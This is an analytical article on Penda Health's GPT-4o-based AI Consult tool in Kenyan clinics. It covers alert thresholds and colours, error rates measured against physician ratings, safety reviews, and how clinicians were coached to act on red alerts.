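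Penda was stricter about vital signs. Korom and colleagues used few-shot examples to make the model give a red alert when vital signs were missing, arguing that clinicians can't properly choose tests or reach a diagnosis without them. But under the published criteria, a record with no vital signs is red, while one missing only some is usually yellow unless the missing measurement matters for the complaint.

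Once clinicians were using the tool, they found other alerts that made no sense in their clinics. OpenAI mentions one for missing blood pressure in children, which Penda doesn't routinely measure. The clinics have no blood pressure cuffs for children, so clinicians couldn't have resolved that alert. The published prompt now includes an instruction not to expect blood pressure readings for children under 12. In response to clinicians' feedback, Penda also stopped the model from asking for history that its clinics don't routinely collect and tests they can't provide.

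The record software automatically added a line to the chief complaint field stating that severity and duration were "not recorded", even when the clinician had described both in the notes. Penda also corrected for this, by telling the model in the prompt for investigations to look in the notes instead.

These repairs were quick to make, since editing a prompt is easier than collecting data and training a new model. But they also change what a colour means, and Penda was still adjusting the prompts during the first month of the rollout. The same note could have been red in early February and yellow in March, so some of any fall in red alerts between February and April could come from the new wording. Comparing clinicians with and without the tool in the same week avoids this problem, provided shadow mode ran the same prompts.

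### Why more alerts can fix fewer problems

A lower threshold for red catches more problems, but more may go uncorrected if clinicians start ignoring the alerts. The numbers in the following example are invented and don't describe AI Consult's actual performance.

Suppose the software runs 1,000 checks, and 50 of them involve a serious problem. A strict threshold produces 50 red alerts, 35 of them correct. A loose threshold produces 250, of which 45 are correct. Clinicians heed 90% of the alerts under the strict threshold. Under the loose one, they see so many false alarms that they heed only 50%.

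| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Red alerts | 50 | 250 |
| Correct alerts | 35 | 45 |
| False alarms | 15 | 205 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 70% | 18% |
| Serious problems flagged, out of 50 | 70% | 90% |
| Share of alerts that clinicians heed | 90% | 50% |
| Serious problems fixed | about 32 | about 23 |

The loose threshold flags ten additional serious problems, but clinicians fix about nine fewer than they do under the strict threshold. They also act on about 103 false alarms, compared with about 14 under the strict threshold, and some of those changes could lead to needless tests or take away a drug the patient needed. If a visit has five checks, the strict threshold interrupts the clinician about once every four visits, and the loose threshold does so more than once per visit.

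The result depends on how much clinicians' attention falls. If they heed 70% of the loose threshold's alerts, they fix the same number of problems under either threshold. If they heed more than that, they fix more under the loose one. The example assumes that clinicians heed true and false alarms equally often. In practice they can often tell them apart, which would favour the loose threshold, though they would still have to read 250 alerts. The strict threshold leaves 15 serious problems without a red alert. Yellow alerts might catch some of these if clinicians open them.

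Penda can write a stricter sentence in the prompt, but it can't know how many alerts the sentence will remove until it tries it. A sentence about sexual histories may also change how the model treats other gaps. With a numerical score, Penda could run old visits through the model, plot the problems caught against the false alarms at every cutoff, and choose a cutoff. Penda could still test a new prompt by running the old and new wording on the same logged notes from earlier visits and counting the differences.

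### The same note, a different color

GPT-4o can give different answers to the same prompt. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. Agweyu and colleagues set it to 0.1, close to the minimum of zero. They also capped responses at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, and used a JSON schema, a template that fixes the form of the answer. The schema ensures that the record software can find a colour in the answer, but it doesn't affect whether the colour is right.

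Temperature works by raising each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. At 0.1, the power is ten. To simplify, suppose that the choice comes down to a single token, either "Red" or "Yellow", with initial probabilities of 60% and 40%. The chance of red becomes

0.6¹⁰ ÷ (0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 0.98

The low temperature has turned a moderate preference into near certainty. But if the initial probabilities are 51% for red and 49% for another colour, the chance of red is only about 60%, and two runs on the same note would give different colours almost half the time. Low temperature therefore makes the colour consistent in clear cases but not in close calls, where the difference between an interruption and an optional bell is also hardest to justify.

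Agweyu and colleagues say that the fixed instructions, explicit definitions and examples constrained the model and helped make its results reproducible. That is plausible, but in the main text they don't report running the same notes through the model several times to see how often the colour changed. Such a test would be cheap, at four cents a patient.

Small differences in the notes may affect the colour more than chance does. Penda's clinicians type quickly, with abbreviations and misspellings, and two of them may describe the same child in different words. Even at a temperature of zero, the model could give their notes different colours.

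### Replacing the model

Penda set its thresholds in words, so they depend on how a particular model applies those words. Penda tuned the prompt around what GPT-4o tends to classify as a "serious or critical omission", and a different model given the same prompt could apply different thresholds. A more capable model might detect more real gaps and return red more often, which could bring back the excess alerts that Penda had worked to remove.

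Agweyu and colleagues accept that their results depend on the model version they tested. They describe the trial as a benchmark for its time and expect newer versions to reason better. Better reasoning would probably improve the advice, but it wouldn't by itself keep the number of interruptions at the level Penda wants.

It isn't certain which version the trial tested. Agweyu and colleagues say it was the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but they began recruiting patients on April 22, so a May release couldn't have handled the first visits. *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists GPT-4o versions from August and November 2024 but none from May 2025, though the list may be incomplete. It also shows the plain name "gpt-4o" pointing to the August 2024 version, which OpenAI says the rollout used. If Penda's software requested the model by that name, both studies may have run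 on the same version. Agweyu and colleagues may also have given the wrong year, since OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024.

It is not publicly clear which model AI Consult uses as of December 2026. A story about the trial this summer by NPR, the US public radio network, names GPT-4o and doesn't mention a successor. Penda can't keep any version indefinitely, because retired models stop accepting requests after their shutdown date, according to OpenAI's developer guidance. Penda could prepare for a change by running the new model in shadow mode on the same notes as the old one and having clinicians review the cases where the colours differ.

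## What each colour does on the clinician's screen

The colour of GPT-4o's answer determines how much of it the clinician has to look at.

| Colour | What appears | What the clinician has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | A green checkmark | Nothing |
| Yellow | A ringing bell | Nothing, though a click opens the advice |
| Red | A pop-up with the advice | View and acknowledge it before continuing |

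Screenshots in the paper by Korom and colleagues show that clinicians can click either a green checkmark or a yellow bell to open the message behind it. They can rate any answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Agweyu and colleagues report that in the randomized trial, clinicians could also copy parts of the advice into their notes. This saves typing, but advice can end up in the record before the clinician has acted on it or told the patient.

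Michigan Public describes the yellow alert as "click me". But in its story about an infant's heart defect, a yellow box "pops up" on the clinician's computer, which sounds more like the red display. In the 2025 screenshots, the yellow box opens only after the clinician clicks the bell. The clinician in the story may have clicked it, or Penda may have changed the display since those screenshots.

Korom and colleagues justify the red pop-up by saying that red marks a high probability or severity of harm, so the alerts are likely to be true positives and can safely interrupt. But an alert for a severe harm isn't likely to be a true positive if the harm is improbable. Most children with a fever and a headache don't have meningitis, so most alerts about possible meningitis will be false alarms. The interruption may still be worthwhile because the disease is so dangerous, but seeing mostly false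 alarms can teach clinicians to dismiss the alert.

### How the interface got its bell and checkmark

Penda's first design for the automatic version had only red pop-ups, so Penda had to choose between interrupting the visit for less serious problems and not showing them to the clinician. Testing before the launch showed that many chances to improve care involved these less serious problems, so Penda added the yellow bell to show them without a pop-up.

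In one published case, a 30-year-old woman had vaginal itching and a whitish discharge, and her clinician had ordered only a urine test. GPT-4o returned a yellow alert, shown as a bell, and explained that a vaginal swab would be more useful for finding the cause, such as a yeast infection. The clinician ordered the swab. If the tool had only red pop-ups, the woman would probably have had just the urine test, or her clinician would have had to stop for a problem that wasn't dangerous.

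The early interface also showed nothing when the model found no problem. A clinician who had just finished a field couldn't tell whether the notes had passed or the answer was still on its way, so clinicians waited in case a yellow or red alert was coming, even though the tool was meant to stay in the background. Penda fixed this with the green checkmark, which confirms that the check has run. On a slow connection, clinicians can also see from the missing checkmark that no answer has arrived yet.

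A green checkmark means only that the model found no important problem in what the clinician typed. If the clinician missed a heart murmur and wrote that the heart sounds were normal, the model can't detect the mistake. Clinicians may read more into the checkmark. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer interviewed by Michigan Public, likes hearing that "you're on the right track" and compares the tool to a superior who comments on her work.

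### One red alert from start to finish

The case of the toddler with diarrhea who was prescribed metronidazole shows how the red display works. A clinician had treated the 11.5 kg child for vomiting the day before. The vomiting had stopped, but the child had passed several watery stools with mucus since the morning. The examination found no dehydration, and the laboratory found no blood or parasites in the stool.

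The clinician diagnosed gastroenteritis (an infection of the gut) and planned to treat it with oral rehydration solution, zinc and a five-day course of metronidazole syrup, taken three times a day.

AI Consult returned a red alert. According to the alert, metronidazole isn't indicated for uncomplicated gastroenteritis when the laboratory has found no parasite, so the child would be taking an antibiotic unnecessarily. The recommendations were to stop the drug, continue the oral rehydration solution and zinc, monitor the child's hydration, and teach the mother which signs of dehydration mean she should return.

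The clinician had to acknowledge the pop-up and then removed the metronidazole. Removing it would have triggered a new check. Korom and colleagues say the new result will probably be yellow or green if the clinician has dealt with the problem, but they don't give the second colour in this case.

The final record also contains a new instruction to give 115 ml of the solution after every loose stool, or 10 ml per kilogram of the child's weight. The published red alert didn't include a volume. The clinician may have added it unprompted. It may also have come from the second check, since Penda's instructions to the model include fluid volumes. The record includes the clinician's advice to the mother to keep breastfeeding but not the warning signs, which the clinician may have explained without writing them down.

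Five days of metronidazole would not have put most children in danger, but there is still an argument for a pop-up. In *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, which reports the views of an expert panel, one panelist suggested rating an interaction as more severe when an easy alternative exists, because there is less reason to accept the risk. Here the right treatment was already in the plan, and the clinician only had to delete a line.

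### Acknowledging an alert without following it

The clinician could also have acknowledged the alert and sent the metronidazole prescription to the pharmacy unchanged. The pop-up requires a click before the clinician can continue, but it doesn't block any treatment.

Clinicians need the freedom to override an alert because the model can be wrong. In the end-of-rollout survey, one clinician complained of getting a red alert for prescribing injections, even after documenting that the patient was vomiting everything and so couldn't have kept tablets down. If the software had blocked the injection, the clinician would have had to find a way around it or send the patient away without proper treatment.

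A clinician can also read an alert carefully and leave the plan unchanged. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* reports that hospital clinicians found some pop-ups "good to know", although these often didn't change what they did. They objected to pop-ups that were too sensitive, or technically accurate but irrelevant to the patient.

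A clinician may click an alert away without reading it. The metronidazole alert is about 70 words long and takes roughly 15 seconds to read, but only a second to click away. The software can log the click, though Penda wasn't yet tracking acknowledgments early in the rollout. A click can't show whether the clinician disagreed with the advice or never read it.

Many hospital systems ask for a reason when a clinician overrides a warning. Korom and colleagues don't describe any such request in AI Consult. Not asking for a reason saves time, and O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the reasons clinicians enter in hospitals explain little. But in the randomized trial, clinicians didn't follow the advice in nearly a quarter of the red alerts that physicians reviewed, and even rough reasons would have helped Penda find the bad alerts among them.

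### Severity levels in hospital software

Hospitals have sorted drug-interaction warnings into tiers by severity for many years. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) used the records of 71,350 alerts to compare a hospital that displayed these warnings differently according to severity with one that displayed them all the same way. Clinicians complied with 29% of the alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other.

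*Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation slide that seems to describe the same comparison, breaks down the result for drug-drug interaction (DDI) warnings by level. For the most severe interactions, compliance was 100% with tiers and 34% without. The tiered hospital reached 100% because its software blocked these orders (a hard stop), so the figure doesn't show that the warning persuaded clinicians.

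AI Consult has no hard stop, so the second level is a closer match for its red alerts. Clinicians accepted only 29% of second-level warnings at the hospital with tiers and 11% at the one without. The slide's suggested explanation is that clinicians at the tiered hospital got fewer pop-ups and were less tired of them. That is plausible, and Penda kept yellow advice behind a bell for the same reason. But the two hospitals also had different staff and patients, which could also have affected compliance.

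Labeling a warning as severe is not enough to get clinicians to follow it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers two years at a hospital in Leuven, Belgium, where the software produced 38,409 alerts it classed as "very severe". Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. One combination, a newer type of blood thinner with another blood thinner, caused 16,859 of these alerts, and prescribers overrode 92.4% of those. Some prescribers may have been switching a patient from one drug to the other, in which case the overlap could have been brief or existed only in the records.

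The Leuven figures point to a weakness in fixed tiers. The expert panel noted that companies selling interaction databases rate severity for a generic situation because they have no information about the particular patient. GPT-4o assigns its colour after receiving the clinician's notes, so it could in principle return green when they give a good reason for an unusual prescription. The complaint about injections suggests this doesn't always work, but AI Consult still has a chance to avoid false alarms that a fixed list would produce every time.

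The panel considered tiers one of the most important ways to reduce overrides, but found no consensus in the literature on how many there should be. Penda's three tiers have the advantage of using familiar traffic-light colours. Clinicians still had to learn what the colours meant in practice, and OpenAI reports that they often ignored red alerts in the first month because they didn't know how important these were.

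### Pop-ups compared with quieter alerts

*Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* provides more direct evidence on pop-ups. This before-and-after study looked at outpatients with acute bacterial sinusitis, for which clinicians often choose a poor antibiotic, as with the toddler's diarrhea. The alert first ran silently, much like AI Consult's shadow mode, and fired 3,137 times without clinicians seeing it. In the second period it fired 3,037 times as a pop-up.

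The share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%, so most patients still didn't get it. The researchers also tracked supportive care, such as advice on relieving symptoms, to check whether prescribing habits were improving generally. Supportive care hardly changed, going from 66% to 71%, which makes it more likely that the pop-up caused the improvement in antibiotic treatment.

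Clinicians took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge the sinusitis alert, and half of them took between four and 15 seconds. At six patients an hour, seven seconds is about 1% of a visit, so closing one pop-up takes little time. But most people could not read all of AI Consult's metronidazole alert in seven seconds. A pop-up that clinicians close this quickly needs its main point, such as "stop metronidazole", in the first few words. The published alert put the instruction to stop the drug after an explanation.

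*Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* also supports using pop-ups. Clinicians responded much more to interruptive alerts about patients' smoking than to non-interruptive ones, and the researchers advised against switching the pop-ups off. But clinicians who postponed an alert saved no time, partly because it came back. The researchers suggested longer gaps between repeats, or a limit of two or three per visit. AI Consult's alerts can also come back, but Korom and colleagues don't describe a limit of this kind.

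These studies probably make pop-ups look more effective than they are. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that alerts improved prescribing in 50 of 56 studies that compared periods before and after a change or followed trends over time, but in only eight of 13 randomized trials. Other improvements at the same time may explain some of the before-and-after results, or researchers may have been less likely to publish disappointing findings. Ten of the 13 trials didn't report whether patients did better.

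### What the yellow bell can miss

The bell protects clinicians' attention, but some useful warnings go unread because a clinician with a queue outside has little reason to open a message marked as optional. The swab case went well because the clinician opened the alert, or at least corrected the plan after the bell rang. Korom and colleagues chose that case as an illustration, and their main results don't include how often clinicians opened yellow alerts. The bell was an excellent compromise if they opened nearly all of them, but if they opened only one in ten, most of the advice that Penda added yellow alerts to deliver went unread.

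Penda could make yellow advice easier to notice without turning it into a pop-up. The bell is visible, but the advice is hidden until someone clicks. *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases* describes an alternative from the University of California, San Francisco. The system's designers wanted anesthetists to change how they used anesthetic gases, but worried that a pop-up could appear while a patient was in serious trouble. They put a coloured alert at the side of the screen, where the anesthetist could read it without clicking or stopping work.

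A short line beside the field, such as "consider a vaginal swab", would do the same in AI Consult. It would take a second or two to read and wouldn't block anything. But with checks on five fields, these lines could fill the screen, and clinicians might learn to ignore them.

Neither study of AI Consult can show which display works best, because everyone with the tool had the same checkmark, bell and pop-up in both studies. If care improved, nearly all of the improvement may have come from the pop-ups, or the yellow advice may have contributed just as much.

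Penda could find out by giving half the clinicians the bell and the other half a line of text, using the same model and instructions for both groups. It already logs every answer and the final record, so it could count how often clinicians in each group fixed the problems the model had marked yellow. A similar test for red would be harder to justify, because some clinicians would get only a bell for a problem Penda considers critical to safety.

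## Whether the colours match real clinical problems

Clinicians who see many false alarms learn to dismiss good warnings, so AI Consult can avoid alert fatigue only if its red alerts are usually right. Agweyu and colleagues report a similar problem in their safety study of version 1. Penda's clinicians lost confidence in the tool when its advice didn't fit their clinics, which the researchers think is partly why clinicians ignored so much good advice.

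Penda is less likely to hear about mistaken greens than about false alarms, because a green doesn't interrupt anyone and so causes no fatigue and few complaints. But a mistaken green can do harm, since a clinician who had doubts about a diagnosis may dismiss those doubts when the checkmark appears. A low rate of false alarms doesn't show on its own that the alerts are accurate, because Penda could get one by setting a threshold so strict that the tool missed most problems.

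### Error rates by colour

Korom and colleagues compared the last colour GPT-4o gave in each category with physicians' ratings of the visit records. The physicians saw only the clinician's notes, without the colours. The comparison includes the control group's visits, for which the software logged colours in shadow mode. The table gives the share of visits in which a physician found a clinically meaningful error, with 95% confidence intervals.

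| Category | Ended green | Ended yellow | Ended red |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 14.5% (11.0–18.9) | 22.7% (21.0–24.5) | 33.3% (28.5–38.6) |
| Investigations | 30.7% (27.6–33.8) | 32.5% (29.3–35.8) | 29.4% (19.9–41.1) |
| Diagnosis | 20.5% (18.4–22.9) | 35.3% (32.8–37.8) | 46.2% (40.7–51.7) |
| Treatment | 33.6% (29.6–37.9) | 54.0% (51.7–56.3) | 68.1% (64.1–71.9) |

GPT-4o's colours were consistent with the physicians' ratings of history, diagnosis and treatment. The physicians found errors about twice as often in visits that ended red as in visits that ended green, with yellow in between, and each of these differences is very unlikely to be due to chance.

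A clinician who takes a green checkmark to mean there were no mistakes will often be wrong by the standard of the study's own physicians. They found a diagnosis error in a fifth of the visits that ended green for diagnosis, and a treatment error in a third of those that ended green for treatment. Some of these errors reflect a strict rating scale, which counts an unnecessarily broad antibiotic or a minor dosing mistake as a treatment error. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from a diagnostic-quality group at the University of California, San Francisco, calls the study's baseline error rates unusually high and its way of measuring diagnostic errors non-standard.

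The table doesn't give visit numbers, but the widths of the intervals allow a rough estimate. For diagnosis, they fit about 310 visits that ended red, 1,400 yellow and 1,240 green. Multiplying by the error rates gives roughly 145 diagnosis errors in red visits and 250 in green ones. Green visits had more errors despite a much lower error rate because there were about four times as many of them. For treatment, nearly two thirds of the errors were in visits that ended yellow, the colour that gets only a bell.

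These sums show that a clinician who attended only to unresolved reds would leave most of the errors in these records uncorrected. They don't measure how many errors GPT-4o missed at first, because they use final colours. If a red pop-up led a clinician to remove a dangerous drug, the visit probably ended yellow or green and the physician found no error to count.

### Why investigations don't fit the pattern

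For laboratory tests and scans, the colour was unrelated to the physicians' ratings. Error rates were about 30% for every colour, and the small differences between them could easily be due to chance.

Very few visits ended red for investigations. The interval for red is consistent with 20 errors in 68 visits, so the true error rate could be well above or below the rates for yellow and green. But yellow and green had about 800 visits each, enough to detect a difference between them as large as those for diagnosis or treatment.

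Differences between GPT-4o's instructions and the physicians' may explain part of it. Penda tells GPT-4o to look for missing or excessive tests. The physicians' scale counts only missing tests as errors, and a visit with unjustified tests scores a 3 or 4 out of 5. If a clinician orders a full blood count for a simple cold, GPT-4o may correctly flag the test, but the visit is still recorded as error-free. If there are enough alerts like this, the average could hide a real ability to spot missing tests.

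The focus-out trigger may have added to the problem. The interval widths suggest that about 1,700 of the rated visits had a colour for investigations, compared with more than 2,900 for diagnosis. Most likely, clinicians who ordered no tests never typed in the investigations field, so they never triggered its check. If so, the tool would have skipped this check when a clinician forgot to order any tests. The later diagnosis check might still catch the omission, but only after the clinician had settled on a diagnosis.

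### Why 46% isn't the share of correct alerts

The physicians rated visits and never saw the alerts, so the table can't show that 46% of red alerts about diagnosis were right and 54% were false alarms.

A physician and GPT-4o could fault the same visit for different reasons. For the toddler with tonsillitis and anemia, GPT-4o flagged the missing anemia diagnosis. A physician might instead have marked down the tonsillitis diagnosis because the evidence for it was weak. The visit would count as a red alert with an error, even though the alert and the physician had identified different problems.

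A red alert can also be correct by Penda's criteria but look like a false alarm in the table. Penda's prompt calls for red when the clinician leaves out an evident condition. On the physicians' scale, a visit that lacks an important additional diagnosis, such as high blood pressure when the reading is clearly raised, can score a 3, which doesn't count as an error. The score drops to 2 only when the physician considers the omission critical.

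Clinicians' responses distort the figures too. If clinicians with the tool fixed the problems behind the convincing red alerts and left the unconvincing ones alone, the remaining reds would be less reliable than the ones they first saw. The control group doesn't have this problem, because nobody there saw an alert, but Korom and colleagues' table combines the two groups. A separate table for the control group would give a cleaner test of GPT-4o's judgment.

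GPT-4o and the physicians also worked from the same notes, so if a clinician examined a patient thoroughly but wrote only a brief note, the visit could get a red alert from GPT-4o and a low score from the physicians.

### How far physicians agreed with one another

The test can be no more reliable than the physicians' ratings, and the physicians often disagreed. Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits. On a five-point scale, their scores were within one point of each other in 78% of visits for history and in 66% to 69% for the other categories. This is a lenient standard, since a 2 and a 3 count as agreement even though only one of them is an error.

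Korom and colleagues therefore also calculated Fleiss' kappa for whether an error was present. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The physicians' kappa was 0.260 for history, 0.285 for investigations, 0.232 for diagnosis and 0.223 for treatment. Physicians found treatment errors in roughly 53% of visits, so two people marking that share at random would agree about half the time. A kappa of 0.223 means the physicians agreed on treatment in about 61% of visits.

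This happened despite video training, office hours for questions and a set of model answers that three physicians had agreed on. Primary care notes often lack detail, and competent doctors disagree on questions such as whether a child with a fever and a red throat needs an antibiotic.

Disagreement of this kind usually makes a tool look worse than it is. If every visit either contains a treatment error or doesn't, and each physician independently misjudges the same share of visits, equally often in both directions, then two physicians agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their 61% agreement would therefore imply that each is wrong about 26% of the time. A physician would then report errors in 74% of even a flawless tool's red visits and 26% of its green ones. AI Consult's figures of 68.1% and 33.6% are not far from those.

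The calculation is crude and shouldn't reassure anyone much. Applied to diagnosis, it implies that visits ending green contained no real errors, which is hard to believe. Physicians reading the same sparse note will tend to be misled in the same direction, so their mistakes aren't independent. When they disagree about standards rather than facts, there is no single right answer for the tool to match.

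Korom and colleagues also had two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the visits with the same form. On treatment errors, the models' kappa with the physicians was about 0.34, higher than the physicians' kappa with one another. Agreement between models and physicians was also slightly higher on history and diagnosis, and about the same on investigations. This suggests that individual physicians added a good deal of random variation to the ratings. The models may still be biased judges of AI Consult, because OpenAI also made GPT-4o, the model AI Consult uses, and they may miss the same problems.

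### A panel's review of 1,000 red alerts

The randomized trial came closer to evaluating the alerts themselves. Agweyu and colleagues gave 1,000 red-alert outputs to the trial's panel of six Kenyan family physicians, who had 10 to 16 years of experience in the country.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Red alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 (49.4%) |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 (42.4%) |
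| Neutral | 40 (4.0%) |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 (3.1%) |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 (1.1%) |

The panel approved of 91.8% of the alerts and objected to 4.2%. Agweyu and colleagues define the neutral group in the text as neither unsafe nor inappropriate, but label it "not safe/not appropriate" in their flow diagram. If the diagram is right, the panel objected to 8.2%.

Either way, this is a good result for a general-purpose model with written instructions. It also makes it less likely that clinicians ignored alerts because the advice was often dangerous. When Penda's staff reviewed red alerts during the rollout, they also found them generally of high quality.

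However, safe advice isn't necessarily worth an interruption. A reminder to record how long a cough has lasted is safe and appropriate for nearly every patient with a cough, but clinicians would soon find it unbearable as a pop-up. The panel rated whether the advice was sound, but testing the red threshold would also require judging whether the advice justified interrupting a busy clinician. The panel did find most of the clinicians' responses to these alerts unjustified, which suggests it thought much of the advice mattered.

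This difference may explain how the trial's 92% fits with the rollout, in which physicians found no diagnosis error in more than half of the visits that ended red. An alert can give reasonable advice to a clinician who hasn't made a meaningful mistake. The rollout's raters also had to find errors themselves, whereas the trial's panel could see the model's explanation. GPT-4o writes confident, well-organized prose, and a reviewer who reads its argument first may agree with it more readily. Asking the panel to list the problems in each note before showing them the alert would have reduced this effect.

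The review can't show what AI Consult missed, because it covered only red alerts. A tool that returned red for one obvious case a week and green for everything else could get a perfect score. Agweyu and colleagues also don't say in the main text how they chose the 1,000 alerts or how often panel members agreed about them. Given the rollout's kappas, the boundary between "definitely" and "mostly" safe probably depended a lot on who reviewed the alert.

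Clinicians also rated the tool during the rollout, giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to 19,493 of 155,450 responses. Of those votes, 5.5% were negative. The negative share was about 13% in the first two weeks, while Penda was still changing the prompts, and then stayed between 4% and 7%. The votes cover all three colours and only one response in eight, so they don't give an error rate for red. In the survey, some clinicians asked for answers closer to Kenyan guidelines, and one wanted the tool to stop "exaggerating certain conditions that require simple management".

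### What reviewers found in version 1's advice

Penda had some evidence about the quality of GPT-4o's advice before it built the automatic version. Early in version 1's use, its quality team took 100 random cases and compared the notes before the request, the model's response and the final notes. They scored each response from 1 to 5, with 5 for outstanding feedback, 3 for neutral and 1 for actively harmful advice, such as an unnecessary test, an inappropriate diagnosis or a treatment plan that was wrong for the setting. Korom and colleagues report 64 fives, 21 fours and 14 threes. One case had too little documentation to score, and none of the responses was unsafe.

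In the safety study by Agweyu and colleagues, 30 Kenyan physicians judged the first "comprehensive consult" response in each of the study's 1,469 visits. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%), and rated 37 of these as major safety concerns and 78 as minor.

Inappropriate medication was the most common problem, with 54 cases. The model left out a critical alternative diagnosis in 37 cases and gave a wrong diagnosis in 17, and the dose was incorrect or unsafe in six. Follow-up reviews by Penda's quality team found no patient who was harmed as a result.

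The physicians also found hallucinations, meaning invented or clinically inaccurate content, in 50 responses (3.4%). Fourteen involved a drug name or abbreviation that the model had misread. In one, the clinician had written "FGC" for "fair general condition" and the model expanded it to "female genital circumcision". In eight others the model misinterpreted a measurement, such as by treating an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal when it is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 meters.

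Mistakes like these matter more in version 2, where a misread abbreviation could set off a pop-up. In version 1, they appeared in advice that the clinician had asked for and could skim past. The published vital-signs prompt includes an instruction to consider oxygen saturation but doesn't mention altitude.

### Why the audit found no harm and the safety study found 115 cases

Chance alone can't explain the gap between zero and 7.8%. If 7.8% of responses had been harmful by the audit's standard, the probability of finding none in 99 would be 0.922⁹⁹, or about one in 3,000. For the major concerns, at 2.5% of responses, it would be about 8%. So the audit may have been too small to pick up the serious cases, but for the rest the two groups of reviewers must have applied different standards.

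The safety study used a broad definition of harm that included leaving out a critical diagnosis, while the audit's examples of harmful advice were all things the model had recommended. A Penda reviewer could have given an incomplete response a 3, and 14 responses got that score. The comprehensive consult's length also gave the model more room to include something a physician would object to.

Agweyu and colleagues later re-examined the cases rated as major. Many were judgment calls, and in most of them the model had failed to correct a clinician's existing mistake, such as a wrong treatment, rather than introduced a new danger. One physician reported 10 of the 37 major cases (27%), even though each reviewer handled at most 120 records, or about 8% of the visits.

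The physicians judged 1,455 of the 1,469 responses to be wholly or mostly in line with local guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 responses they rated harmful must have been among them. A harmful rating therefore did not always mean a poor opinion of the whole response, since a response could follow the guidelines in most respects and contain one bad suggestion.

The audit's zero for harm is also open to doubt, because its reviewers worked for the organization that had built the tool and scored harm at the bottom of a scale designed mainly to measure usefulness. The safety study's reviewers were more independent, though Penda recruited them and some of its staff were among the study's authors. The evidence suggests that version 1 rarely proposed something dangerous that the clinician hadn't already planned, and more often missed an existing mistake, which is also a failure for a safety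 net.

Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Some of this difference probably reflects how much easier it is to leave a record alone than to edit it. The 58% comes from 67 harmful recommendations that appeared wholly or partly in the final notes. Where the model had endorsed the clinician's own mistake, the clinician could "follow" the advice by doing nothing. Following beneficial advice usually meant changing the plan, and clinicians left the notes unchanged in 62% of all visits.

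The harm rate for version 1 doesn't apply directly to version 2, which gives shorter answers and has more local guidance in its prompts. The drop from 7.8% to the trial panel's 4.2% doesn't prove that the tool became safer, because the trial covered only red alerts and addressed a different question. A review of red alerts would rarely include mistakes that the tool endorsed, because version 2 would usually show a green checkmark for them.

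## How clinicians were brought to act on red alerts

A correct red alert helps the patient only if the clinician acts on it, and a clinician can close AI Consult's pop-up and carry on. Penda's clinical leaders chose a single figure to measure whether clinicians were responding. This was the left-in-red rate, the share of visits in which the model's final response in at least one category was red.

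Suppose a clinician leaves anemia out of a child's diagnosis and gets a red alert. The clinician adds the anemia, and the software rechecks the field and returns green. If every other check also ends green or yellow, the visit started red but wasn't left in red. But if the clinician also prescribes an antibiotic the child doesn't need, closes the resulting red alert and sends the prescription to the pharmacy, the visit counts as left in red, even though the clinician fixed the diagnosis.

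Korom and colleagues list three possible reasons for a high rate. Clinicians may not have seen the alerts, in which case engineers need to repair the software. They may have seen the alerts without reading them, in which case coaching or shorter messages might help. Or they may have read them and decided not to act, in which case somebody has to find out whether the clinician or the model was right. The rate doesn't show which reason applies, so Penda had to examine individual visits, using a data system that held the notes sent to the model, the colours it returned and the final record.

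A visit can also stay red because the model repeats an alert that the clinician has already answered in the notes, as may have happened with the injections for the vomiting patient.

### How the rate fell from 40% to 20%

When the rollout began, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert. The control clinicians couldn't see the alerts, so the similar rates meant the pop-ups were having almost no effect. Over the first month, the clinicians with AI Consult did only slightly better than the control group. This worried Penda's leaders because they had reviewed the red alerts and found most of them good.

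Some of the problems were technical. Responses were slow, and red alerts did not reliably appear on clinicians' screens early in the induction period. Penda fixed these problems in February and began active deployment on March 1.

Penda picked a high-performing clinician in each clinic as a peer champion, who showed colleagues how to use AI Consult and gave them weekly feedback. Branch managers explained why the tool mattered and what its limitations were. At training sessions, clinical leaders presented real cases in which a colleague had received a red alert and acted on it, and the group discussed how the patient's care had improved. Obong'o and colleagues also concluded from their study of version 1 that successful adoption depends on clinical champions.

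Penda also sent each clinician their own left-in-red rate and told them which tenth of their peers they ranked in. Many were surprised by their ranking. Clinicians with high rates got personal coaching, and Penda publicly recognized clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

The left-in-red rate among clinicians with AI Consult fell to 20%, while the control group's stayed at 40%. Among the best performers, at the 10th percentile of clinicians, the rate fell from 20% to zero. Rates at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles also fell considerably.

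At the 90th percentile of clinicians, ranked by how often they left visits in red, the rate rose again toward the end of the campaign. Korom and colleagues suggest that these clinicians may have been generally disengaged. If so, the campaign did least for the patients whose clinicians ignored the most alerts. But some of these clinicians may have had a poor internet connection or good reasons to disagree with the model, and a few unusual visits can raise the rate of a clinician who sees few patients. Different clinicians may also have been at the 90th percentile in different weeks.

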